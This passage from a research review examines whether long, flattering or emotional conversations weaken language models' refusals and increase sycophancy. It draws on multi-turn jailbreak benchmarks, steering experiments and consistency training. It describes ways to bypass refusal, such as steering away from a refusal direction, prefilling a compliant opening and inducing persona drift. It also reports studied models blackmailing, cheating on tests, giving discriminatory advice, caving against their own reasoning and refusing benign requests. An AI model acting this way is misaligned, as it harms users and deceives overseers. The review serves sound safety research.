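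Repeated tries can't explain Salmani and Lewis's results in the same way, because those results show the share of replies that were safe at each depth. If every reply had the same 5% chance of being unsafe, that share would be 95% at both the first reply and the 51st. Something about the later turns must have been different.

### What changes as the conversation goes on

To check whether the assistant's replies got worse because the simulated user became more aggressive, Salmani and Lewis also had Llama Guard label the user's messages. It labeled more of them safe later in the conversation, while the replies continued to get worse. This suggests that the earlier conversation influenced the assistant. However, a message can look harmless and still advance a harmful request. If the assistant has already described how to do something dangerous, "Can you say more about the second part?" is enough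 to get more detail.

The researchers also let conversations continue after an unsafe reply, so a model that had complied once could keep complying. The safety rate could therefore fall even if a model that was still refusing never became easier to persuade. Suppose that at each turn a refusing model has an 18% chance of starting to comply, and a complying model has a 5% chance of going back to refusing. If all the first replies are safe, then 43% of the sixth replies and 22% of the 51st will be safe. Llama 3.2 3B had these rates on the medical request.

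In this example, only the model's previous reply matters, and the number of turns has no effect of its own. The drop in safety would then come from a kind of commitment effect, in which the model tends to repeat what it did in its last reply, rather than from a gradual loss of resistance. The example doesn't fully match Salmani and Lewis's description, because its safety rate levels off after about 16 replies, whereas they describe a further decline near the end. But it shows that most of the drop could occur without length itself weakening refusal.

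A better measure for this purpose is the hazard, which *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) defines as the chance that a model fails on a given turn if it has not failed before. If long conversations weaken a model that is still refusing, its hazard should rise as the conversation continues. Salmani and Lewis's published rates combine first failures with continued ones, so we can't tell from them whether the hazard rose. Salmani and Lewis do not claim that length alone caused the decline.

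A direct test of length would place a long harmless conversation before a harmful request, but the closest evidence comes from much shorter conversations. *ALTSTEER* (2026) placed one harmless question and answer on the same topic before each harmful request. An internal signal linked to refusal was active for 89.5% of the requests, compared with 93.0% without the earlier exchange. Jordan likewise found that one harmless exchange made little difference to whether models granted requests for usable material. One harmless exchange therefore seems to weaken refusal only slightly, though neither result rules out a larger effect after 50 exchanges.

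*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026) tested how models answer children and found that repeated follow-up questions often made answers worse on subjects such as health, self-harm and online safety. Answers to harmless questions were generally more stable, which is some evidence that long conversations don't make all answers worse. But harmless questions also give a model fewer opportunities to say something unsafe, so this comparison can't fully separate the effect of length from the effect of subject.

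Context may affect sycophancy and refusal differently. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) cites a finding by Jain and colleagues that interaction context can make a model more sycophantic regardless of what the context contains. If the effects do differ, a long conversation might make a model more likely to agree with the user without making it much more likely to grant a harmful request.

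Developers can reduce at least some of the decline. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that the company's latest models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations selected as likely to cause failures. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports further improvements of 50% in long conversations involving suicide or self-harm and 16% in those involving harm to others. OpenAI did not give the underlying rates for the later improvements, and both sets of results come from its own tests. Still, they suggest that a longer history can also help a model recognize that an ordinary-looking request is dangerous.

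### How search and scoring affect success rates

Research on multi-turn attacks often reports success rates above 80%, but these rates depend heavily on how many tries the attacker gets and which judge scores the answers. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *MT-JailBench*, using five published attack methods and 159 harmful requests. They first ran each method with its original settings, which allowed up to 50 exchanges. They then limited every method to ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts after failure. Separately, they compared each method's own judge with a stricter rule that counted a success only if three AI judges agreed.

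The table averages the published success rates of the five methods.

| Model attacked | Original settings | Limited tries | Three judges must agree | Both restrictions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 81.2% | 68.3% | 49.5% | 41.8% |
| GPT-5 | 53.6% | 36.6% | 23.1% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 82.4% | 68.6% | 49.7% | 41.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.3% | 56.0% | 41.7% | 32.2% |

Limiting the number of attempts lowered the average success rate by 13 to 17 percentage points, and the stricter judging lowered it by about 30. With both restrictions, GPT-5's rate fell by almost three-quarters. Some of the apparent danger of long conversations therefore comes from extra attempts, and even more from lenient scoring. Some methods also abandon a failed conversation and start a new one with no history, so any success gained this way can't come from the earlier conversation weakening the model's refusals.

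But repeated tries don't explain everything. Zhang and colleagues limited the tries of one method, which writes each message in response to the model's previous answer, and its success rate changed by no more than about 5 points. Replacing the way it writes messages reduced success far more than changing its rules for retrying. The content of each message therefore seems to matter more than the number of turns. The study did not test the same content in single messages, so it can't show how much the conversation itself contributed.

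### The same content in one message or several

Studies that compare single messages with conversations often vary other things too. *M2S* (2025) cites success rates above 70% for people attacking models over several turns, compared with single-digit rates for automated single-message attacks against strong defences. A skilled person may be a better attacker than a program in either format, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of the conversation alone.

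Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, gave eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta the same content either in one message or divided among several, and labelled the answers by hand. The single-message version succeeded 21.0% of the time and the multi-turn version 24.1%. With only 382 labelled cases, the 3.1-point difference could be due to chance.

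The averages were similar, but individual models differed more. Of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% worked only over several turns and 8.3% worked only as a single message. Of those on GPT-3.5, a third worked only as a single message and none worked only over several turns. However, Gibbs and colleagues ran each version only once, and some attacks that worked in only one format would probably have given mixed results if repeated in the same format.

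The older models often failed to understand what the user was asking, which also complicated the comparison. Among the attacks they understood, 28.7% of single-message attacks and 36.1% of multi-turn attacks succeeded. This suggests a somewhat larger advantage for conversations, but the two groups contain different attacks and the models are now very old. In general, content from a multi-turn attack can also work in a single message. Testing only one format is therefore risky, but a successful long attack is not by itself evidence that length weakened refusal.

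### Holding a position for 25 turns

Sycophancy research has also moved towards longer conversations. SYCON-Bench (Hong et al., 2025) counts how many rounds of pushback a model withstands before it concedes, as *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) explains. Each SYCON-Bench conversation lasts five turns, and the user follows a fixed script.

*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to 25 turns and replaced the script with a simulated user, played by Claude Sonnet 5, who responded to the model's last message. It used 100 questions that assumed a false fact and 100 requests for advice that assumed a stereotype. A conversation ended when the model collapsed, meaning it stated the false fact or stereotype as a general truth in its own words.

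By turn 25, the four commercial models had collapsed on 65% to 97% of the false facts and 20% to 62% of the stereotypes. Tang and colleagues conclude that short tests underestimate sycophancy, and they are right about the chance that a model will give way at some point. But these rates include every collapse up to that turn, so they can only stay level or rise as a conversation gets longer, and they don't show that a model's resistance weakened.

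The hazard, which is the share of conversations still going at the start of a period that collapse during it, is more informative and can be calculated from the published rates. The last four columns below show it for the stereotypes.

| Model | Collapsed by turn 5 | Collapsed by turn 25 | Turns 6–10 | Turns 11–15 | Turns 16–20 | Turns 21–25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% | 20% | 10% | 2% | 7% | 2% |
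| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9% | 21% | 7% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30% | 55% | 23% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 62% | 22% | 7% | 7% | 5% |

In all four models, the risk was lower after turn 10 than in turns 6 to 10. No model showed signs of resisting for 20 turns and then weakening. But the fall in risk doesn't prove that models became firmer. Conversations in which the model was easy to sway ended early, so the later turns come mostly from conversations in which it was hard to sway. This could hide a real loss of resistance within each conversation.

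The results were less uniform for false facts. Gemini 3.1 Pro collapsed on 51% of them by turn 5 and on 86% of the rest in the next five turns, so its resistance did seem to weaken early in the conversation. The collapse rate did not rise as clearly in the other three models.

The kind of user mattered as well as the number of turns. By turn 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro had given in on 20% of the false facts when Tang and colleagues used SYCON-Bench's fixed script, and on 50% when the simulated user adapted to its replies. *FIGS* (2026) objects that Tang and colleagues' conversations amount to nearly continuous cross-examination. It also criticises SYCON-Bench for failing to distinguish giving in from changing an answer for a good reason. Few people argue about one fact for 25 turns, so the rates describe how models behave under unusual pressure rather than how often they give in to ordinary users.

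None of the simulated user's 24 tactics was praise for the model. The closest were emotional appeals, after which the model's position weakened 44.3% of the time, compared with 21.6% after plain disagreement. Saying the correction felt hurtful was most strongly associated with a weaker position. Because the simulated user chose its own tactics, it may have made emotional appeals when the model was already wavering. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* did not find emotional messages more effective than repetition.

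The effect of a tactic may also change as the user repeats it. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text, and found that appeals to authority had more effect than social pressure in a single turn but less effect over several turns. If praise works similarly, a test with one compliment could underestimate the effect of repeated compliments.

Tang and colleagues also read the reasoning of four models at the point where they gave in. The reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of cases, depending on the model and the type of question. In one case, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreeing with the user as a lie, but the model agreed anyway. This suggests that the models often gave in without being persuaded. Tang and colleagues interpret this behavior as a choice to please the user, but a model that had learned to obey a persistent user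 could produce the same reasoning.

The researchers included a base model, OLMo 3 7B, which could have helped show whether training was responsible. But it often repeated the same reply regardless of what the user wrote, so they left it out of further analysis.

### Sycophancy and harmful compliance in the same models

If long conversations weakened refusal by making models more sycophantic, sycophancy and failures of refusal should occur together. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found a moderate correlation of 0.36 between the two in several generations of Gemini models, which leaves most of the variation in one unexplained by the other. The models generally rejected openly unethical proposals (average sycophancy score 1.72) but were much more sycophantic when users wanted their egos flattered (3.27). *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) also tested each model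 for both problems, but with separate sets of prompts.

Tang and colleagues came closer to measuring both in a single long conversation. In the stereotype conversations, they also recorded whether the model advised the user to treat someone differently because of their group. Such advice is harmful, but it is not the same as forging a document or giving instructions for a weapon.

| Model | Collapsed on the stereotype | Gave discriminatory advice |
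| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21% | 4% |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 44% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55% | 30% |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 62% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 41% |

The models that collapsed more often tended to give more discriminatory advice, but not consistently. Gemini 3.1 Pro and OLMo 3 7B Think collapsed equally often, yet Gemini gave such advice in almost three times as many conversations. Models also gave discriminatory advice without collapsing into agreement, as GPT-5.6 Terra did in six of its eight conversations with such advice. One model told a traveller that they didn't have to believe everyone in a country was dangerous, but should act as if they did.

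The advice rates may be too low for models that collapsed early, because Tang and colleagues ended each conversation when the model collapsed. Continuing the conversations for several more turns would show whether a model that has just agreed with a stereotype becomes more willing to help the user act on it.

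## What inside the model links warmth, drift and compliance

When a model both agrees too readily and refuses too little, the same internal state may drive both behaviours, or its developer may have trained it less carefully in several ways. Comparing finished models can't separate these explanations. Researchers can better distinguish them by changing one thing inside a single model and checking which behaviours change with it.

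In the simplest version of the idea, praise puts a model into a warm or eager state in which it agrees more and refuses less. Recent experiments have found internal states that affect agreement, refusal or both, but they did not test whether a user's praise produces those states. Some of the results are also hard to reconcile with the idea.

### Pushing a model in one direction

Researchers often find a direction in a model's internal activity by contrast. In an early example, *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, the researcher recorded a model's activity on pairs of sycophantic and non-sycophantic texts and averaged the differences. Steering then adds the direction to the model's activity while it writes:

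new activity = old activity + strength × direction

If the list of numbers at one token held only 3 and 1, and the direction was (0.6, 0.8), steering with a strength of 2 would change the list to (4.2, 2.6). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives how far the list lies along the direction, which is 2.6 before steering and 4.6 afterwards.

If steering changes a model's behaviour while the prompt stays the same, the added direction must have caused the change. But strong steering can put the model into a state that no real conversation would produce, so the direction's effect under steering may differ from its effect in ordinary use.

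### Emotion vectors in Claude

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) is the work closest to the idea of a warm state. The researchers listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid" and "brooding", and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters who felt each emotion. They then fed the stories back into the model and extracted the pattern of activity typical of each emotion. They call this pattern an emotion vector.

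The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. When researchers raised only the dose in a user's message about taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. Anthropic does not claim that the model feels anything.

According to *The Geometry of Yes*, an online essay about the study, the "loving", "happy" and "calm" vectors were linked to sycophancy. Suppressing positive emotions made Claude less sycophantic but harsher. This supports part of the idea, since a warmer internal state went with more agreement.

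A warmer state isn't necessarily less safe in general. The "calm" vector was linked to more sycophancy, but steering towards it reduced two more serious kinds of misconduct, blackmail and cheating. In one test, Claude played an email assistant that learned it was about to be replaced and that the executive responsible was having an affair. An early version of the model resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Steering towards "calm" lowered that rate, and steering towards "desperate" raised it. The two vectors had the same effects on cheating in programming tasks that couldn't be completed honestly.

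No user asked for the blackmail or cheating, so neither is harmful compliance. A test of the model's preferences is closer to it. The researchers offered Claude pairs of activities from a list of 64, which included helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings. Steering Claude with a positive emotion while it read an option made it more likely to choose that option. This suggests that a pleasant context could make a bad request more attractive, although Claude only chose between descriptions of activities and did not carry them out.

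None of Anthropic's published examples include a user praising the model. The "loving" vector became active when a user said everything was terrible, and the "angry" vector when a user wanted help exploiting young people who spent heavily. The vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to what the model is writing or about to write, rather than a lasting mood. If the tenant's thanks for the second letter activated the "happy" vector, it could be inactive again by the time the assistant answered the request for a doctor's note.

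The study also found that Claude's emotion vectors came from pre-training and that later training changed when they became active. This later training made "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and "enthusiastic" less active, the reverse of what one would expect if it had simply produced an eager, cheerful assistant. However, the comparison covers everything Anthropic did after pre-training, so it can't isolate the effect of rewarding approval.

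### Do refusal and agreement share a direction?

Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in a model's activations could control whether the model refused. If sycophancy and harmful compliance both came from a general tendency to say yes, steering a model away from refusal should also make it agree with users more.

The refusal direction in Llama 3.1 8B does not control a general tendency to give in to users. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that subtracting this direction cut the model's refusal of harmful requests from 86.5% to 2.0%, but also cut its agreement with users' stated opinions from 77.6% to 66.4%. Adding the direction lowered agreement too, to 57.0%.

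The falls in agreement may not mean much, because any disturbance that made answers more random would bring agreement closer to 50%, the rate for a model that ignores the user. Still, the result gives no sign that a model becomes more agreeable when it loses its ability to refuse.

Sun and colleagues did find another direction that moved both behaviours. Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are). The researchers built 27 emotion vectors from 211,225 texts labelled by emotion, then found the directions that best matched the model's own ratings of each emotion's valence and arousal. The table shows the results of steering along the arousal direction.

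| Arousal | Refuses harmful requests | Agrees with user on politics | Agrees with user on philosophy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowered | 93.5% | 61% | 65% |
| Unchanged | 86.5% | 78% | 69% |
| Raised | 59.5% | 84% | 71% |

Steering the model toward higher arousal made it refuse less and agree more, as the idea of a shared state predicts. Steering in random directions had little effect on either. The effect on refusal also appeared in two Qwen3 models, though they needed much stronger steering. The effect on agreement was small for philosophy. Stronger steering is hard to interpret because at the highest strength, where refusal fell to about 5%, between 29% and 71% of the answers written under arousal steering were no longer normal text.

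Warmth should correspond more closely to valence than to arousal, and the results for valence were less consistent. Making the model's state less pleasant cut agreement on politics from 78% to 47%, which fits Anthropic's findings. But on questions about language research, agreement fell whether the researchers made the state more or less pleasant.

The results for emotion vectors are also hard to fit with the idea. Adding a "joy" vector raised refusal of harmful requests from 86.5% to 95.5%, and adding vectors for anger, disgust, excitement, fear and sadness also raised it. Lower arousal made Llama less sycophantic, but the "calm" vector was associated with more sycophancy in Claude. These two results may not conflict, because the studies used different models and methods, and calm is pleasant as well as low in arousal. But they don't establish a general rule about which emotional state makes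 a model easier to exploit.

Sun and colleagues think the arousal direction works largely through vocabulary. Llama began 83.4% of its refusals with "I", usually followed by "can't", while helpful answers often began with "Here" or "Yes". Raising arousal made the helpful openings more likely and the refusing ones less likely. To test how much these words matter, they froze the scores of 21 typical tokens at their values from the start of the answer. This cut refusal from 86.5% to 26.0%. Freezing 21 random tokens had no effect.

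This fits the earlier finding that refusal depends heavily on the first few tokens. It also means arousal could change refusal without changing anything like a wish to please. The explanation is less convincing for sycophancy, because the opinion tests were multiple choice, so the model didn't need to write "yes" or "sorry" to answer.

The researchers also put emotional sentences before harmful requests, but all 15 were gloomy, such as news that a friend was ill. These sentences lowered both valence and arousal, and the one that shifted them most raised refusal by 30%. Praise might raise both and weaken refusal, but this would need a separate test, especially since "joy" had the opposite effect.

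Sycophancy may also lack a single direction to compare with the refusal direction. Vennemeyer and colleagues found nearly unrelated directions for praise and for agreement with errors, so an overlap between refusal and one of them would not imply an overlap with the other.

### The Assistant Axis

Alternatively, a long or emotional conversation may pull a model out of its usual character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) looked for an internal measure of that character in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

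They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant and reviewer to ghost and demon. For each role, they combined five sets of instructions with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers, and averaged the model's activity over the answers that played the role well enough. They also averaged its activity when it answered as itself. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the model's usual self and the average role:

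Assistant Axis = average activity as itself − average activity across the roles

Evaluators, analysts and consultants lie near the Assistant end in all three models. Bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters tend to lie near the other end. Lu and colleagues call movement away from the Assistant end persona drift.

### Which conversations cause drift

To see when drift occurs, the researchers had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the Assistant end during coding and writing, but drifted away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. This happened in all three models, whichever model played the user.

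The messages that caused the most drift asked the model to reflect on its own workings, demanded that it describe its experiences, asked for a particular literary voice, or revealed emotional vulnerability. Praise was not among them. Requests for checklists, technical explanations, practical advice and edits kept the model in character. On this evidence, an assistant should stay close to its usual character when a tenant asks for a letter and then a firmer version, even if the tenant compliments it.

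The model's position on the axis also depended more on the user's latest message than on the model's earlier position. The content of a user's message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next answer's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. Drift in these conversations may therefore come more from users repeatedly sending messages that cause it than from accumulated history.

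In one conversation, Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play a broker who sold inside information, and it answered several unethical requests. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, which returned Qwen to its normal range. When the user next asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the repeated runs.

### From drift to harmful answers

To measure the link with harm, the researchers used 2,750 opening exchanges in which a model played a role and answered an unrelated question. They followed each with 440 harmful questions. The further the opening had taken the model from the Assistant end of the axis, the more harmful answers it tended to give. The correlations ranged from 0.39 to 0.52, so position on the axis accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation.

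The role the model played also mattered. The angel and demon roles were at similar distances from the Assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers as the demon. Conversations that opened near the Assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers. Leaving the usual character seems to make harmful behaviour possible but not certain.

These openings assigned the model a role, so they don't show that ordinary drift has the same effect on harmful requests. The evidence for that comes from individual conversations. In one, a simulated user insisted that Qwen was more than a pattern-matching program and had become aware. Qwen first gave cautious answers, then drifted and called the user a pioneer. In another, a distressed user became attached to Llama, which eventually encouraged the user's wish to leave the world behind.

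The first case is closest to flattery, because the user kept telling the model it was special. But the user also pressed it to reflect on its own nature, which causes drift by itself. In both cases, the model did harm by encouraging a vulnerable person, not by forging a document or giving instructions for a weapon.

### Keeping a model in character

Lu and colleagues then tried to prevent drift with activation capping, which steers a model only when it falls below a chosen point on the axis:

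new activity = old activity − direction × min(position − limit, 0)

In the two-number example, the list started at position 2.6. With a limit of 4, the difference is −1.4, so the formula adds 1.4 times the direction and brings the position up to 4. If the position is already 4.6, the smaller of 0.6 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes. The researchers applied the limit at several layers at once and set it close to the average position of the model's normal answers.

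The researchers tested capping in Qwen and Llama with 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful question with instructions to play a character likely to answer it. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60%, although Anthropic's shorter account puts it at roughly 50%. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. In the conversations with vulnerable users, the capped models stayed supportive but encouraged contact with other people. They chose the capping settings based partly on how well those settings did on the same kinds of test, so capping might work less well on new ones.

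### A more helpful character was a safer one

Lu and colleagues found that steering models towards the Assistant end of the axis reduced harmful compliance. This is some of the best evidence against the simple hypothesis that training models to be helpful makes them easy to exploit, because if that were true, pushing a model further towards its helpful character should increase harmful compliance. The three models gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time when given the questions alone, and 65.3% to 88.5% of the time when also instructed to play a harmful character. Steering towards the Assistant lowered this higher rate significantly, and steering away raised it slightly.

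The models usually still discussed the question but moved to a harmless answer, so they did not achieve this mainly by becoming colder or refusing everything. When the researchers steered two base models towards the Assistant, the models more often described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful, and as having jobs such as therapist or consultant. Kindness and safety therefore lie partly in the same direction, and this overlap exists before a model is trained to be an assistant.

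But developers train the Assistant to be harmless as well as helpful, so moving a model along the axis can't show what more helpfulness would do if harmlessness stayed the same. The test also used prompts that worked by giving the model a different character. Flattery encourages the model to remain the helpful character it already is, so it could stay close to the Assistant end and still forge the doctor's note for a grateful tenant.

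*Playing Devil's Advocate*, a study of sycophancy, makes this more plausible. It tested two models and found that steering them towards doubting or scrutinising characters reduced agreement with users who were wrong. Unlike steering with a direction built specifically for sycophancy, this did not make the models less accurate when users were right. The default Assistant is therefore not the least sycophantic character these models can play, even though it is among the safest when someone asks for harmful help.

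### Teaching a model to ignore cues

Developers might be able to train models to ignore flattery without knowing which internal state links it to compliance. Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way with or without a cue that shouldn't matter. For example, developers could pair the tenant's plain request for a forged note with the same request preceded by praise. If the model refuses the plain request, training pushes it to refuse the flattering one too.

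Consistency training teaches a model to behave with the cue as it does without it, so even perfect consistency would only remove the cue's effect. Wang and colleagues' largest model trained on flattering answers would refuse more often under pressure, matching how often it refuses when asked directly. The base version of that model refused more often under pressure than when asked directly, so its refusals under pressure would fall slightly. If a model would forge the note for anyone who asked, consistency training could teach it to do so more reliably.

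*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of consistency training on Gemma 3 4B and 27B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen3 4B and 8B. One version trains the model to give the same answer with and without the cue. The other three each train it to keep a different part of its internal activity the same in both cases: the main list of numbers at each token, the activity in the layers that process each token separately, or the attention pattern, which determines how much the model draws on each earlier token.

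For sycophancy, they trained the models on 4,000 prompts and measured how much more likely a model was to give an answer when the prompt suggested it. They also used the older opinion test. In separate runs, they trained the models on harmful requests and tested each one on 300 new requests. The table shows averages of the published results for the five models.

| What training keeps the same | Effect of a suggested answer | Agrees with user's opinion | Harmful compliance |
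| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No consistency training | 28.9 points | 90% | 27% |
| The answer | 23.6 points | 79% | 28% |
| Activity in the token-processing layers | 5.9 points | 84% | 29% |
| Attention | 0.5 points | 84% | 23% |
| The main list of numbers | 1.1 points | 80% | not tested |

Matching internal activity almost eliminated the effect of a suggested answer but reduced agreement with opinions much less. Two of the methods hardly changed harmful compliance. Matching attention had opposite effects in two models, which the average obscures. It lowered harmful compliance from 42% to 18% in Gemma 3 4B but raised it from 4% to 25% in Qwen3 4B, which had refused nearly all harmful requests.

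The average also doesn't show whether these models began to refuse harmless requests. That is a real risk, because the researchers trained only on harmful requests that a model refused when asked plainly but granted in some other form, so the target response was always a refusal. Their checks of mathematics, common sense and factual accuracy found little change, but a model can do as well on these as before and still refuse an innocent question about medicine.

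Other results show why needless refusal should be tested separately. When Sun and colleagues added the refusal direction to Llama, refusals rose from 19.7% to 93.3% on one set of safe questions and from 8.4% to 94.4% on another. Gautam and colleagues found a different overcorrection when they trained a model not to adopt a historical figure's identity after reading facts about that person. Matching activity in the token-processing layers completely stopped the model from adopting these identities, but it also lowered the judge's score for answers involving benign figures from 90 to 60 out of 100.

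### What one remedy did to the other problem

The averages come from separate training for each problem, so they don't show whether one treatment fixes both. To test this, Gautam and colleagues trained copies of Gemma 3 27B against one problem and checked how they did on others.

Training against sycophancy reduced the effect of a suggested answer by at least 85%, but compliance with harmful requests on one test fell only from 49% to 47%, a difference that could easily be chance. In another test, the researchers wrote a compliant opening to the model's answer and let the model continue. This opening raised compliance by 52 percentage points before the training and by 34 points after it.

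Training on harmful requests was meant to reduce harmful compliance but didn't, and the compliance rate was 51% afterwards. It did reduce sycophancy, cutting the effect of a suggested answer to 42% of its original size.

The third copy learned to stay composed when a user kept rejecting its answers. Its signs of frustration almost disappeared and its sycophancy barely changed, but harmful compliance rose from 49% to 87%. The researchers think it had learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which helps with users who are hard to satisfy but is dangerous when they want something harmful. These results come from one model, but they show that training for better behaviour under one kind of social pressure can weaken refusal.

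### Why a shared remedy would not prove a shared cause

Even if one kind of training had fixed both problems, they could still have had different causes. Consistency training targets a cue's effect, whatever the reason for that effect. Suppose a professor's wrong answer sways a model because pre-training taught it to defer to experts, and a tenant's praise sways it because later training rewarded approval. Training the model to ignore both cues could fix both problems.

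The same caution applies to feature injection. It worked under pressure in the larger models Wang and colleagues tested, but this did not show that flattery and refusal depend on the same mechanism.

Gautam and colleagues had more success finding the mechanisms behind their sycophancy results than behind their harmful compliance results. In Gemma 3 4B, the three training methods that match internal activity changed the model in similar directions. Copying one layer's activity from a trained model into the original corrected up to 78% of the answers that the original had got wrong by following a suggestion and the trained model had got right. Training on the answer itself changed the model differently.

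The researchers suspected that text added to a harmful request to get around refusal works by drawing the model's attention away from the request. In three models, such text did draw attention away, but by about the same amount whether the model complied or refused. Removing the output of certain attention components reduced harmful compliance, so attention does play some part. But in these experiments the researchers did not link attention's role in harmful compliance to the mechanism they had found for sycophancy.

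A failure to transfer also doesn't prove that the causes are separate. The sycophancy training used suggested answers, and a model could learn to ignore those without learning to ignore compliments. None of the six problems in the study was praise from the user, so its results don't show whether training a model to disregard flattery would make it refuse more of the harmful requests that follow it.
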